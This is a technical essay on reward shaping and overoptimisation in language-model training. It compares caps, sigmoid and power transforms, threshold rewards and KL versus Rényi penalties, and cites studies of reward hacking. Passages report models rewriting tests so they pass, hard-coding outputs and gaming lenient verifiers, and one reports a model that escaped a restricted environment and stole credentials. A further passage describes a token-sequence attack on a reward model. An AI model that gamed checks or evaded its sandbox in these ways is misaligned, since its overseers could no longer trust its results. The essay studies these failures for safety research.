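Wang and colleagues also trained a model to be both helpful and harmless. If raters judge the two qualities independently for any given response, the probability that it is good on both is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the developer can add the two log-sigmoid rewards.

Suppose response A beats the reference 90% of the time on each quality, while response B beats it 99% of the time on one and 45% on the other. Their raw Bradley-Terry scores add up to the same total, because the products of their odds, 9 × 9 and 99 × 45/55, are both 81. After the transform, A is good on both qualities with probability 0.81 and B with probability 0.45, so at a beta of 1 training favours A by a factor of about 1.8. If B's win rate on its stronger quality rises to 99.5%, B has the higher raw total, but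 A still has the higher transformed total.

Transforming rewards before adding them can reorder the totals and so change which response best-of-n keeps, whereas a strictly increasing transform of a single reward cannot. Wang and colleagues drew up to 191 responses per prompt and counted a win when the chosen response beat the base model's median on both qualities. Choosing by the sum of transformed rewards won more often than choosing by the best weighted sum of raw rewards.

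They don't attribute this result to less reward hacking, because best-of-191 has a KL divergence of only about 4.3 from the base model and they saw little hacking that close to it. The transformed sum did better because it stopped a very high score on one quality from making up for a poor score on the other. In PPO training, the gap between the transformed and raw sums became much larger at high divergence, where the raw sum's win rate fell.

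### When the bad response has an ordinary score

The flattering falsehood in version 2 is a harder case for saturation. With beta at 0.5, the exact optimum is as follows:

| Response | Base model | Raw rewards | Capped at 1.5 | Capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answer | 50.1% | 4.9% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Good answer | 30.0% | 21.9% | 33.0% | 52.9% |
| Excellent answer | 9.9% | 53.4% | 29.6% | 17.5% |
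| Flattering falsehood | 10.0% | 19.8% | 29.9% | 17.6% |
| Average true value | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Training on raw rewards doubles the share of falsehoods, so the mis-ranking does harm. A cap at 2, which fixed the problem in version 1, changes nothing here, and lower caps make the average worse. A cap at 1.5 makes the falsehood more common, because the excellent answer loses its lead and no longer displaces it. A cap at 1 reduces the falsehood's reward, but it reduces the excellent answer's reward by twice as much.

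The capped models also drift less, but weakening the penalty is not enough to fix their low averages. With a cap at 1.5, no value of beta gives an average above about 0.62, and with a cap at 1 the average never reaches 0.80. Raw rewards with beta at 1 give an average of 0.73 at a divergence of only 0.27, which is a higher average and a lower divergence than either capped model in the table.

The log-sigmoid is gentler because it creates no ties. Suppose the developer follows Wang and colleagues and sets the reference at the 85th percentile of the base model's scores, which is 1 in version 1 and 1.5 in version 2. With beta at 0.5, the results against raw rewards at the same divergence are:

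| | KL divergence | Log-sigmoid | Raw rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (rare exploit) | 0.30 | 1.04 | 0.76 |
| Version 2 (common falsehood) | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On these numbers, the log-sigmoid is a good choice for a developer who doesn't know which kind of error to expect, because it gains a lot in version 1 and loses a little in version 2. But it can't fix version 2. The 85th-percentile response there is the falsehood itself, so a response counts as "good" only if it is at least as appealing as a flattering falsehood.

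### Where reward models go wrong

Errors near the top of the scale do the most damage under strong optimisation. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simple model in which the true values of the base model's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The proxy uses the same range of scores but may give them to the wrong responses. With beta at 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum puts 63% of the probability on the top-scoring tenth of responses. If the proxy reverses the order of the best responses, the win rate looks acceptable at first but collapses as the KL divergence grows. The win rate soon approaches the optimum if the proxy ranks the best tenth correctly, even when it misgrades all the rest.

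This result supports a cap only if the top of the ranking is wrong. Suppose the proxy reverses the order within the top tenth. As beta approaches 0, the trained model gives responses worth 0.90, the worst of that tenth. A cap at 0.9 makes the whole tenth tie, which raises the average to 0.95. But if the proxy had ranked the top tenth correctly, the uncapped model would have approached 1, and the same cap would have lowered the average to 0.95. We can't tell from the scores alone which case applies.

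Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy at both ends of the scale for rewards based on a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that another language model checks. Depending on how they wrote the rubrics, the rewards agreed with a GPT-4.1 judge on 66% to 70% of pairs of weaker responses, but on only 40% to 49% of pairs of stronger ones. They counted ties as errors, and two strong responses often satisfy the same criteria, so many of the errors may be ties rather than wrong rankings. Accuracy below 50% therefore does not necessarily mean that the rewards ranked stronger responses worse than chance. A cap on the reward would not separate tied responses. Zhang and colleagues instead added criteria that distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones, which delayed overoptimisation.

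Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, looked directly for reward models whose highest scores are misleading. Let Q(u) be the average true value of responses at quantile u of the proxy's scores, so that Q(0.99) describes responses at the 99th percentile. The average true value of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

When n is 64, about half of the weight is on the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues prove that V can fall as n grows only if Q decreases somewhere, so a fall in V at large n suggests that Q decreases near the highest scores.

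The study covered 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, with 32 responses per prompt and known correct answers. Failures at the highest scores were rare, and all of them were in code generation. A separate test used 256 answers to each mathematics problem. None of the four reward models showed a clear decline in accuracy as n, the number of answers to choose from, increased when they were given both the question and the answer. One model's accuracy did decline when it was given only the answer, peaking at n = 4 instead of 64 and ending 6 percentage points below that peak at n = 256.

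These findings are evidence against the idea that the highest scores are usually the least trustworthy. On most of these tasks, a cap would have discarded useful information. The findings are much weaker evidence about rare exploits. A pool of 32 responses would contain no example of version 1's exploit 97% of the time, and samples from a fixed model don't include exploits that a model would learn only through training.

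Errors also seem to be common in the middle of the scale. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlap substantially, and some correct answers score below incorrect ones to the same problem. To build a clean test set, the researchers had to keep only pairs in which the correct answer scored at least 2 points higher.

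Both kinds of error can come from one simple source. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution. If right answers have the higher average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n improves at first and then gets worse, because the highest scores increasingly belong to wrong answers. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

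n = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

Suppose right answers have a mean proxy score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The formula puts the turning point near n = 7. If right and wrong answers are equally common, wrong ones outnumber right ones at scores above about 3.5, and a cap there would help. But the proxy also scores the wrong answer higher in 29% of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and most of those pairs lie below the cap, where capping has no effect.

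### Exploiting pass-or-fail rewards

Rewards that are either 0 or 1 are a good test of how much a bound can help, because every success earns the same 1 and no score can be suspiciously high. Developers use them widely to train models on mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer. Reshaping these rewards also adds little, since applying any increasing curve to the two scores under a KL penalty has the same effect as changing beta.

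Such a reward gives a false pass the same score as a real one. The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues calls this compression, and notes that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may become indistinguishable to the checker. Responses with the same score keep the odds they had relative to each other in the base model at the KL-penalised optimum. If the base model solves a problem honestly 30% of the time and cheats 0.1% of the time, cheating can therefore never exceed about 0.3% of the trained model's responses. But if it solves a harder problem only 0.01% of the time and cheats at the same rate, cheating makes up 91% of all passes, and its share of the trained model's responses approaches that figure as the penalty weakens.

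Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model gets one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. The training reward was 1 if the test passed and 0 otherwise, plus a basic reward for formatting. A separate check of the arithmetic, not used in training, showed whether the model had really solved the problem.

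When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with this reward, only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the task. The researchers then repeated the training after fine-tuning the models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only those that passed the test. In about 1.2% of the examples, o4-mini had passed by cheating, without being told to. The fine-tuned models almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but several learned to within 100 steps. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most likely output, nearly always by rewriting the test so that it would pass, and its ability to solve the problems honestly collapsed.

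The tendency also carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among the model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that were cheats, such as hard-coding the expected outputs, rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero. Both runs used the same pass-or-fail reward, so the difference came from the model's inclinations before reinforcement learning.

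The rise from almost nothing to 96% is much larger than the exact optimum implies for problems the model can often solve. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) offers a likely explanation. The exact solution treats each prompt separately, but a real model shares parameters across prompts. Honest solutions differ from problem to problem, while a trick such as rewriting the test works on every problem, so each success with it reinforces it on all the others. In the paper's experiments, exploitation increased with the range of prompts on which the same wrong answer passed, and giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect.

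Errors in a pass-or-fail checker don't always lead to exploitation. *Wrong the Same Way* cites earlier work in which checkers with error rates of up to 20% reduced final performance by less than one point. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never found the other two. Random errors give a model no consistent trick to learn, so the error rate alone is a poor guide to the risk of exploitation.

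The kind of wrong answer that passes matters more. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles whose answer should be a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". A checker that only compares labels also accepts a list of the individual trains that go east. Models in the GPT-5 family sometimes gave such lists, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 never did. GPT-5-mini did so 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

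To find the cause, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model with different checkers. With the lenient checker, the model increasingly gave lists of names instead of rules. The stricter checker renamed the trains before testing the answer, so a list of names failed but a real rule still passed. With this checker, the gap between apparent and real success stayed near zero. The stricter checker changed the ranking of the responses, which no curve applied to the lenient checker's scores could have done.

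Rubrics show a similar contrast. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model judged each criterion as met or not met, and a panel of stronger models checked its decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, about 39% of the newly credited criteria were wrong early in training, and this share later rose by about 25 percentage points. With a stronger judge using the same two scores, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

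In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked an action. They could measure the true value of an explanation exactly, because a program worked out which facts had decided the outcome. One flawed reward checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations with them. Its proxy reward reached 0.94, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.87.

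The pass-or-fail reward, which checked only the final decision, failed differently because nearly every response got the decision right and earned 1. The training algorithm learns from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps, and its true score barely changed. A saturated reward like this is hard to exploit because it no longer gives the model anything to learn from.

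Reward hacking also occurs in training much closer to commercial practice. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic deliberately trained one of its large Opus-class models on 80 production environments it knew were exploitable. The model learned to exploit them, and in later simulations it broke out of a restricted environment and stole credentials to obtain an answer key.

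Bounded scores can also make cheating harder to detect. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, which evaluates AI models, looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3. On tasks with open-ended scores, METR chose which runs to inspect by looking for unusually high scores. That method failed on another set of tasks, where scores could not exceed 1 and many were pass or fail, so METR had to use a second model to read the outputs and report suspicious ones. A developer who caps a continuous reward can avoid this problem by also recording the raw score, but a pass-or-fail check doesn't produce one.

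## Does the curve matter when the ranking stays the same?

Most tests of reshaped rewards compare a raw score with a flattened one. Two studies from 2026 examine the role of shape more directly. One stretches high scores, which a cap would compress, without changing their order, and finds that this can cause overoptimisation. The other derives the bounded reward that would serve a user best if the learned score were correct. That reward is a sharp step, but the result addresses a problem quite different from mis-ranking.

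### Stretching the scores

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, passed a proxy reward through the curve

f(r) = sign(r) × |r|^κ

with the power κ set to 1, 6, 8 or 10. A power of 1 leaves the reward alone. The higher powers keep every score's sign and never reverse or tie two scores, but they change the gaps enormously. At a power of 8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004, a score of 1 stays at 1, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The curve is almost flat near zero and very steep at both ends, roughly the opposite of a sigmoid.

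This transform gives an ordinary reward heavy tails. If the scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the chance of exceeding s shrinks roughly as exp(−s²/2). The stretched reward exceeds t only when the original exceeds t^(1/κ), so that chance shrinks roughly as exp(−t^(2/κ)/2). For any κ above 2, it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which is the condition for catastrophic Goodhart under a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues describe the transform as a stress test and acknowledge that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts.

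They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on ordinary dialogues to produce the base model. The proxy was a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They centred and rescaled its scores before applying the power. They then trained the base model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt, here four, and uses no critic. Training ran for up to 1,500 steps with beta at 1. Every 10 steps, they tested the model on 128 new prompts and scored its responses with a stronger, 1.7-billion-parameter reward model that was not used in training.

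With powers above 1, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the model moved away from the base model, while the judge's score rose and then collapsed. The gap between the two grew clearer as the power increased. The data, the models and the order of the proxy's scores were the same in every run, so the shape of the reward must have caused the difference.

The exponential formula suggests why. If two responses score 1.9 and 2, training on the original scores with beta at 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by 1.1. Raising the scores to the power of 8 widens the gap from 0.1 to 86, and the factor becomes e⁸⁶. The KL penalty barely restrains differences that large, so the optimum is close to that of a pure maximiser. The curve's slope at a score of 2 is about 1,000, which has the same effect near that score as making the penalty about 1,000 times weaker.

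That also makes the result harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues fixed beta at 1 throughout, so they never ran the original scores with a much weaker penalty. Such a run might have collapsed too. The experiment shows that stretching the scores can cause overoptimisation at a given beta, but it doesn't separate the effect of heavy tails from that of a penalty too weak for the size of the rewards.

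The tails in the experiment may also not match the theory. Zhang and colleagues measure tail weight mainly by the average of exp(−0.4 × reward), which was about three million times larger after the transform at a power of 8. Very low rewards dominate this average, whereas catastrophic Goodhart depends on very high ones.

### Why a collapse still needs mis-ranking

Stretching a reward isn't harmful in itself. The running example shows this with beta at 2 and a power of 6:

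| | Average true value, original scores | Average true value, power of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (rare exploit) | 0.72 | −2.00 |
| Version 2 (common falsehood) | 0.56 | 2.00 |

In both versions the power puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring response, which is the exploit in version 1 and the excellent answer in version 2.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward ranks every pair of responses as the true value does, the KL-penalised optimum has a higher average true value than the base model, however much the reward distorts the sizes of the gaps between responses. The theorem assumes that the responses aren't all equally good and that the base model can produce each of them. The covariance formula for KL-penalised training gives a quick proof. When the ranking is right, true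 value and exp(f(r)/beta) rise together, so their covariance is positive and average true value goes up.

The same reasoning rules out average true value rising and then falling as beta shrinks. It changes in proportion to the covariance of f(r) and true value over the model's current responses, which can't be negative if the two always agree on order. So at the exact optimum, a collapse in the judge's score means the proxy and the judge rank some responses differently. A real training run could also deteriorate because a few huge rewards destabilise its updates. Zhang and colleagues think extreme rewards dominated some updates, so the collapse they saw may have had both causes.

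The power transform can make a harmless mis-ranking harmful by giving the top of the ranking far more weight. This is evidence against stretching a reward, since the clear collapses came from the stretched rewards. It is much weaker evidence for flattening an ordinary reward, because going from a power of 8 back to 1 is a different change from going from a power of 1 to a sigmoid, and Zhang and colleagues tested no cap or sigmoid on the original scores.

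### Rényi penalties and the curves they imply

Zhang and colleagues did test a different remedy, which was to replace the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence. For an order α above 1, the Rényi divergence of the trained model from the base model is

log(average of (density ratio)^(α − 1)) / (α − 1)

where the average is over the trained model's responses. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders give more weight to responses that have become very much likelier, even if they are still rare.

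In the earlier example of the standard catastrophic Goodhart construction, raising the score threshold from 1,000 to a million cut the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003, but it increases the Rényi divergence of order 2 from about 11.5 to 18.4. With the Rényi measure, making exploits rarer and more extreme therefore no longer reduces the divergence.

With a limit on Rényi divergence, the best distribution normally has a density ratio proportional to

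(f(r) − t)^(1/(α − 1))

for responses whose reward exceeds a threshold t, and zero for the rest. The threshold depends on how much divergence the limit allows. Suppose, for simplicity, that t is 0 and the power is 8, and compare original scores of 2 and 3. A KL penalty with beta at 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by e^6305. A Rényi limit of order 2 multiplies them by 26, and one of order 9 by only 1.5.

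A KL penalty would give the same distribution as the Rényi penalty if the reward were (beta/(α − 1)) × log(f(r) − t) instead of f(r). So at the optimum, switching to a Rényi penalty is equivalent to keeping the KL penalty and passing the reward through a logarithm, with everything below the threshold ruled out. With a power of 8 and an order of 9, the eighth root nearly undoes the stretching for very high scores.

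Changing the penalty is equivalent to changing the curve in other cases too. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) analyses a KL penalty with its direction reversed, so that it averages over the base model's responses. Training on a reward R with this penalty has the same optimum as training on −beta × log(c − R) with the usual KL penalty, where c is a constant above the highest reward. This curve keeps the order of the scores but gets steeper towards the top. A developer who changes only the penalty may therefore still have changed the effective shape of the reward.

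Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi orders from 2 to 10 at each power. The judge's score typically rose and then levelled off, with no sharp collapse, and higher proxy rewards still went with higher judge scores. Given the equivalence, this is indirect evidence that compressing a badly stretched reward can help without correcting its ranking.

The comparison isn't quite even, though, because Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence. With beta at 1 in every run, the Rényi penalties were at least as strong for any given model, so some of the benefit may have come from optimising less. A second test, which added heavy-tailed random noise to the reward instead of applying a power, also gave stable results with Rényi penalties, but there were no reported KL runs to compare them with. The noise can also change the order of two scores, so this second test doesn't isolate the effect of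 shape.

### An attack through token sequences

The power transform creates extreme rewards artificially, but Zhang and colleagues also tried a setting in which the trained model had to find them itself. They used an attack called TOMPA, in which a language model searches for token sequences that a reward model overrates, whether or not they make sense as text.

The attacking model was Qwen3-1.7B, and the target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series. The researchers passed the attacker's token IDs straight to the target, without converting them to text or including the prompt. The two models use different vocabularies, so a sequence that is ordinary text for one may be nonsense for the other. The researchers trained the attacker on 5,000 real user prompts, with eight responses to each, and compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

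With the KL penalty, the target's reward rose throughout, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The upper tail of the reward distribution also grew heavier. With the Rényi penalties, both scores rose and gradually levelled off, and the upper tail was lighter, especially at order 4.

This is better evidence than the power transform provides that a reward model's own weaknesses can produce extreme rewards. But feeding raw token numbers to a reward model is an unusual way to train, and the separate reward model was given only the decoded answer, without the prompt, so a high score from it doesn't establish that the answer was useful or even relevant.

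*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) suggests that the best degree of compression varies from prompt to prompt. Its method chooses among sampled responses with a rule that lies between exponential weighting, which a KL penalty implies, and linear weighting, which a chi-squared penalty implies. It scales rewards to between 0 and 1 and measures how many candidates score near the top. Where high scores are rare, its analysis favours exponential weighting, which gives the best candidates more weight. Where many candidates score near the maximum, it favours the more cautious linear rule. A single flattening curve for every prompt would miss this distinction. The adaptive method did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

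### The best bounded reward is a threshold

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang and colleagues ask which reward function, with values between 0 and B, a developer should choose to give the user the highest average utility. They assume that the user's utility u(y) for each response is known and that KL-penalised training, or a method that imitates it, will respond to whatever reward the developer supplies.

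They treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other then makes its best reply. The developer moves first by choosing the reward, and the exponential formula gives the language model's best reply. The bound B is meant to limit drift from the base model.

The solution follows from one derivative. Let J be the user's average utility under the trained model. Raising the reward of response y by a small amount d makes y slightly likelier and everything else slightly less likely, and changes J by

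p(y) × (u(y) − J) × d / beta

This is positive if y is better than the current average and negative if y is worse. The developer should therefore keep raising the reward of every above-average response until it reaches B, and lowering the reward of every below-average response until it reaches 0. Only a response exactly at the average can have a reward between 0 and B.

The best reward is thus a step whose threshold equals the average utility of the model trained on that reward. There is always exactly one such threshold. To find it, take the base model's average of u(y) − m for a trial threshold m, giving responses at or above m a weight of exp(B/beta) and the rest a weight of 1. This quantity falls steadily as m rises and equals zero at the correct threshold, so bisection can locate it quickly.

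Wang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a political question that has two possible answers. The base model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user's utility is 1 for the left-leaning answer and 2 for the neutral one. If beta is 1 and the developer uses these utilities as rewards, the odds of a neutral answer become (0.1/0.9) × e, or 0.30, which is a probability of 23%. The average utility is then 1.23. If the developer instead sets the reward to 0 for the left-leaning answer and 3 for the neutral one, the odds become (0.1/0.9) × e³, or 2.23, which is a probability of 69%. The average utility is then 1.69.

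The improvement is real, but with only two answers, tripling the gap in reward has the same effect as dividing beta by 3. The original utilities would also give 1.69 with beta at 1/3, so the example shows that the penalty was too strong for this user, not that the original reward had the wrong shape.

If the reward is the true utility, KL-penalised training on it gives the highest average utility possible at the divergence it reaches. Any other distribution with the same divergence and a higher average utility would score better on the penalised objective, which is impossible because the trained distribution maximises that objective. A threshold reward can therefore give higher average utility only by using more divergence. This can happen at a fixed beta, or under a fixed bound B when the threshold reward uses the whole permitted range.

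### When the supposed utility is only a proxy

The derivation assumes that the learned reward is what the user really wants. Its purpose is to overcome the base model's habits when they conflict with the user's preferences. It offers no way to detect or correct a mis-ranking, as the running example shows when the proxy reward takes the place of u:

| | B/beta | Threshold | Responses that earn B | Average true value |
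|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 2 | 1.10 | Excellent answer, exploit | 1.07 |
| Version 1 | 4 | 1.80 | Excellent answer, exploit | 1.73 |
| Version 2 | 2 | 1.26 | Excellent answer, falsehood | 0.45 |
| Version 2 | 4 | 1.79 | Excellent answer | 1.75 |

In version 1 the threshold reward does well because, like a cap at 2, it gives the exploit and the excellent answer the same reward. In version 2 the result depends on the bound. When B/beta is 4, the threshold is above the falsehood's score of 1.5, so only the excellent answer earns the reward. When B/beta is 2, the threshold is below 1.5, so the falsehood also earns the full reward, and the average true value is barely higher than the base model's 0.40. Training on the raw scores raises that average to about 0.87 at a similar divergence.

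A smaller bound can therefore reward a common falsehood that a larger bound would have excluded, even though the smaller bound looks more cautious. The method would not alert the developer to this, because its calculation uses the falsehood's score as its true worth.

### Caps, mean thresholds and soft thresholds

A hard step is fragile in practice, because a tiny change in a score near the threshold can move the reward from 0 to B. Wang and colleagues therefore replace it with

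B × σ(a × (u(y) − m))

where m is the threshold for the prompt and a sets the sharpness. With a at 0, every response earns the same reward and the model stays at its base. As a grows, the curve approaches the hard step. Their curve is therefore a scaled sigmoid with its midpoint at the estimated threshold for each prompt.

They tested it on two methods that steer a model while it writes. Alignment as Reward-Guided Search (ARGS), which they also used in their test of caps, scores each candidate token by asking the reward model to judge the response as if it ended there. Controlled Decoding (CD) instead uses a network that predicts the reward of the finished response. In one comparison, Qwen3-8B answered questions from Reddit, and the researchers measured the average reward under four versions of the score:

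| Reward used for steering | ARGS | CD |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Uncapped | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Plain cap | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Sigmoid centred on the mean score | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Soft threshold | 3.40 | 3.37 |

The plain cap made little difference to ARGS but removed almost all of CD's improvement over the base model. Wang and colleagues explain that a cap scores excellent and merely acceptable responses the same, so the method no longer has a basis for choosing the best. The soft threshold did better than the mean threshold with both methods, which suggests that the position of the bend matters as well as the flattening.

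These numbers are seriously limited as evidence about Goodhart failure because the reward model that scored the responses also steered them. A higher score could mean better responses or more successful exploitation of the reward model, so a cap's lower score isn't necessarily a failure. In a separate test on another dataset, tight caps lowered the average reward but improved GPT-4's verdicts.

GPT-4 also compared the soft threshold with the uncapped methods, on 300 prompts in each of six settings. The soft threshold won or tied 67% of comparisons on average. This result is hard to interpret without the number of ties, because if a third of comparisons were ties, two equally good methods would each win or tie 67% of the time. GPT-4 did not compare the soft threshold with plain capping.

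A stronger check is to steer with one reward model and score with another. The soft threshold beat the uncapped method in all three such tests, by 0.20, 0.31 and 0.06 points. The scoring models use different scales, so these gains aren't directly comparable. When ranking ten responses to the same prompt, one pair of reward models put 31% of response pairs in opposite orders, and another pair did so for 40%. In each such case, at least one model mis-ranked the responses, unless they were equally good.

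The results are also less closely tied to the theory than they first appear. The correct threshold depends on exp(B/beta), which can reach 148 with the ARGS settings in the comparison above, but Wang and colleagues capped this weight at 2 for numerical stability. In version 1 of the running example, where B/beta is 4, the same cap would lower the threshold from 1.80 to 0.72, not far above the average score of 0.50. In practice, the method uses a threshold somewhat above the mean, and the optimal one could be much higher.

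The hard step, which is optimal in theory, worked steadily only with a small bound. With a large bound, sharper curves at first raised the average reward and then lowered it, as the step pulled the model too far from the base model. The theory gives the developer no reason to avoid this, because it includes only the user's utility and assumes the bound is a sufficient safeguard.

### Which premises the experiments drop

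The invariance argument applies to systems that use only the order of the scores. Zhang and colleagues' experiment meets its other conditions, since their curve creates no ties and leaves every mis-ranking in place, but KL-penalised training responds to the sizes of the gaps between scores. If they had used best-of-n on the same batches of responses, all four powers would have selected the same responses and the judge's scores would have been identical.

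This premise often fails in real training. A KL penalty was still the most common form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026, according to Lambert's online textbook. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that some recent large-scale training for reasoning has dropped it. Without a penalty, the exact optimum again depends only on which response has the highest score, so a strictly increasing curve can affect the result only if training stops short of that optimum.

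Wang and colleagues also use a method that weighs rewards against the base model's probabilities, and their hard threshold creates ties as well. The larger difference is that they assume the learned reward has no mis-rankings, whereas the invariance argument starts from them. If the learned reward were the user's utility, a pure maximiser would already give the user the best response, and reshaping would have nothing to fix. Their threshold helps only because the KL penalty keeps the model near a base that the user dislikes.

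Neither study conflicts with the result for mis-ranked pairs under a KL penalty. The result also holds for Rényi penalties, because their density ratio never falls as the reward rises. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly objects to relying on the KL penalty, because it limits how far the model can move but still optimizes it for the same faulty proxy within those limits. When two reward models disagree on 31% of pairs, a developer needs further evidence about which is right, and reshaping either model's scores doesn't provide it.

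## Does bounding improve the goal or only steady the training?

A bounded reward can reduce overoptimisation by making extreme scores less worth pursuing. It can also help by keeping the training algorithm stable, whatever the model is pursuing. The most detailed evidence comes from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which compares several reward-shaping curves in otherwise similar training runs and proposes a new one, Preference as Reward (PAR).

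### Preference as Reward

For each prompt, PAR draws several reference responses from the base model. The reward for a response with score r is then

average of σ(r − r_ref) over the references

Each term is a Bradley-Terry probability, so PAR is the reward model's prediction of how often the response would be preferred to the base model's responses. It lies between 0 and 1. For a given set of references, it strictly increases with r, so it preserves every ranking error the reward model makes.

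The latest version of the paper, from November 2026, gives two design principles. A reshaped reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then saturate gradually. The sigmoid of the centred reward satisfies both. It rises quickly at first because training starts from the base model, whose centred scores are near 0, where the sigmoid is steepest.

Fu and colleagues tested the second principle with a bounded curve that rises slowly at first and speeds up later. The policy trained with it learned more slowly early on than with PAR and showed reward hacking later, so a bound alone isn't enough. The exact S-shape mattered much less. A hyperbolic tangent, two steeper sigmoids and a polynomial fitted to the sigmoid all gave similar win rates when applied to the centred reward, and lower ones when applied to the raw score. One reference response per prompt worked about as well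 as ten.

The main experiments used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and a reward model that matched about 70% of held-out human preferences. The researchers trained with PPO for one epoch (about 33,000 prompts), with beta at 0.005. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the trained model's answers against the base model's. The figures below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, adjusted for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers. The base model scores 50% by definition.

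| Reward | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Standardised with a running mean | 0.03% | 69.9% |
| Clip | 0% | 70.6% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

(The researchers chose each best checkpoint by its win rate on a different test set, which is how PAR's final model can score higher than its best one.)

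The middle column shows that the unshaped model lost almost every comparison by the end of the epoch. When asked for an outline of a presentation on computer chips in aerospace, it produced a string of impressive-sounding words about cosmic threads and celestial gardens.

The last column shows almost no difference between methods. At some point the unshaped run produced a model as good as PAR's best, before further training ruined it. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a 70% win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the small gaps between methods are little evidence that one is better. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR doesn't improve peak performance. Instead, it gives developers much longer to stop training before quality falls. A developer with a reliable judge could have stopped the unshaped run early and had an equally good model.

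This counts somewhat against the idea that PAR gives the model a better goal. In version 1 of the running example, where a cap does improve the goal, it raises the best achievable average true value from 0.76 to above 1.9. The experiment showed no improvement near that size, though the comparison is loose because stopping early isn't the same as choosing a larger beta.

### Why the clip failed and min-max did not

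The clip failed, even though it bounds each reward, because its bounds move during training. Fu and colleagues clipped each score to within one standard deviation of the running mean, which rises as the model learns to score higher. Suppose the mean and the standard deviation both start at 1. The clip then allows rewards from 0 to 2, and a response that scores 6 earns 2. Once the model scores 6 on average with the same spread, the clip allows rewards from 5 to 7, and the same response earns 6. The upper limit rises as the exploit raises the mean, so the model can always earn more by scoring higher.

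Standardising with a running mean has the same flaw. A response earns a positive reward only if it scores above the model's recent average, however high that average is. PAR's references come from the base model and stay fixed, so a response 6 points above its reference earns a reward of 0.998 at any stage of training.

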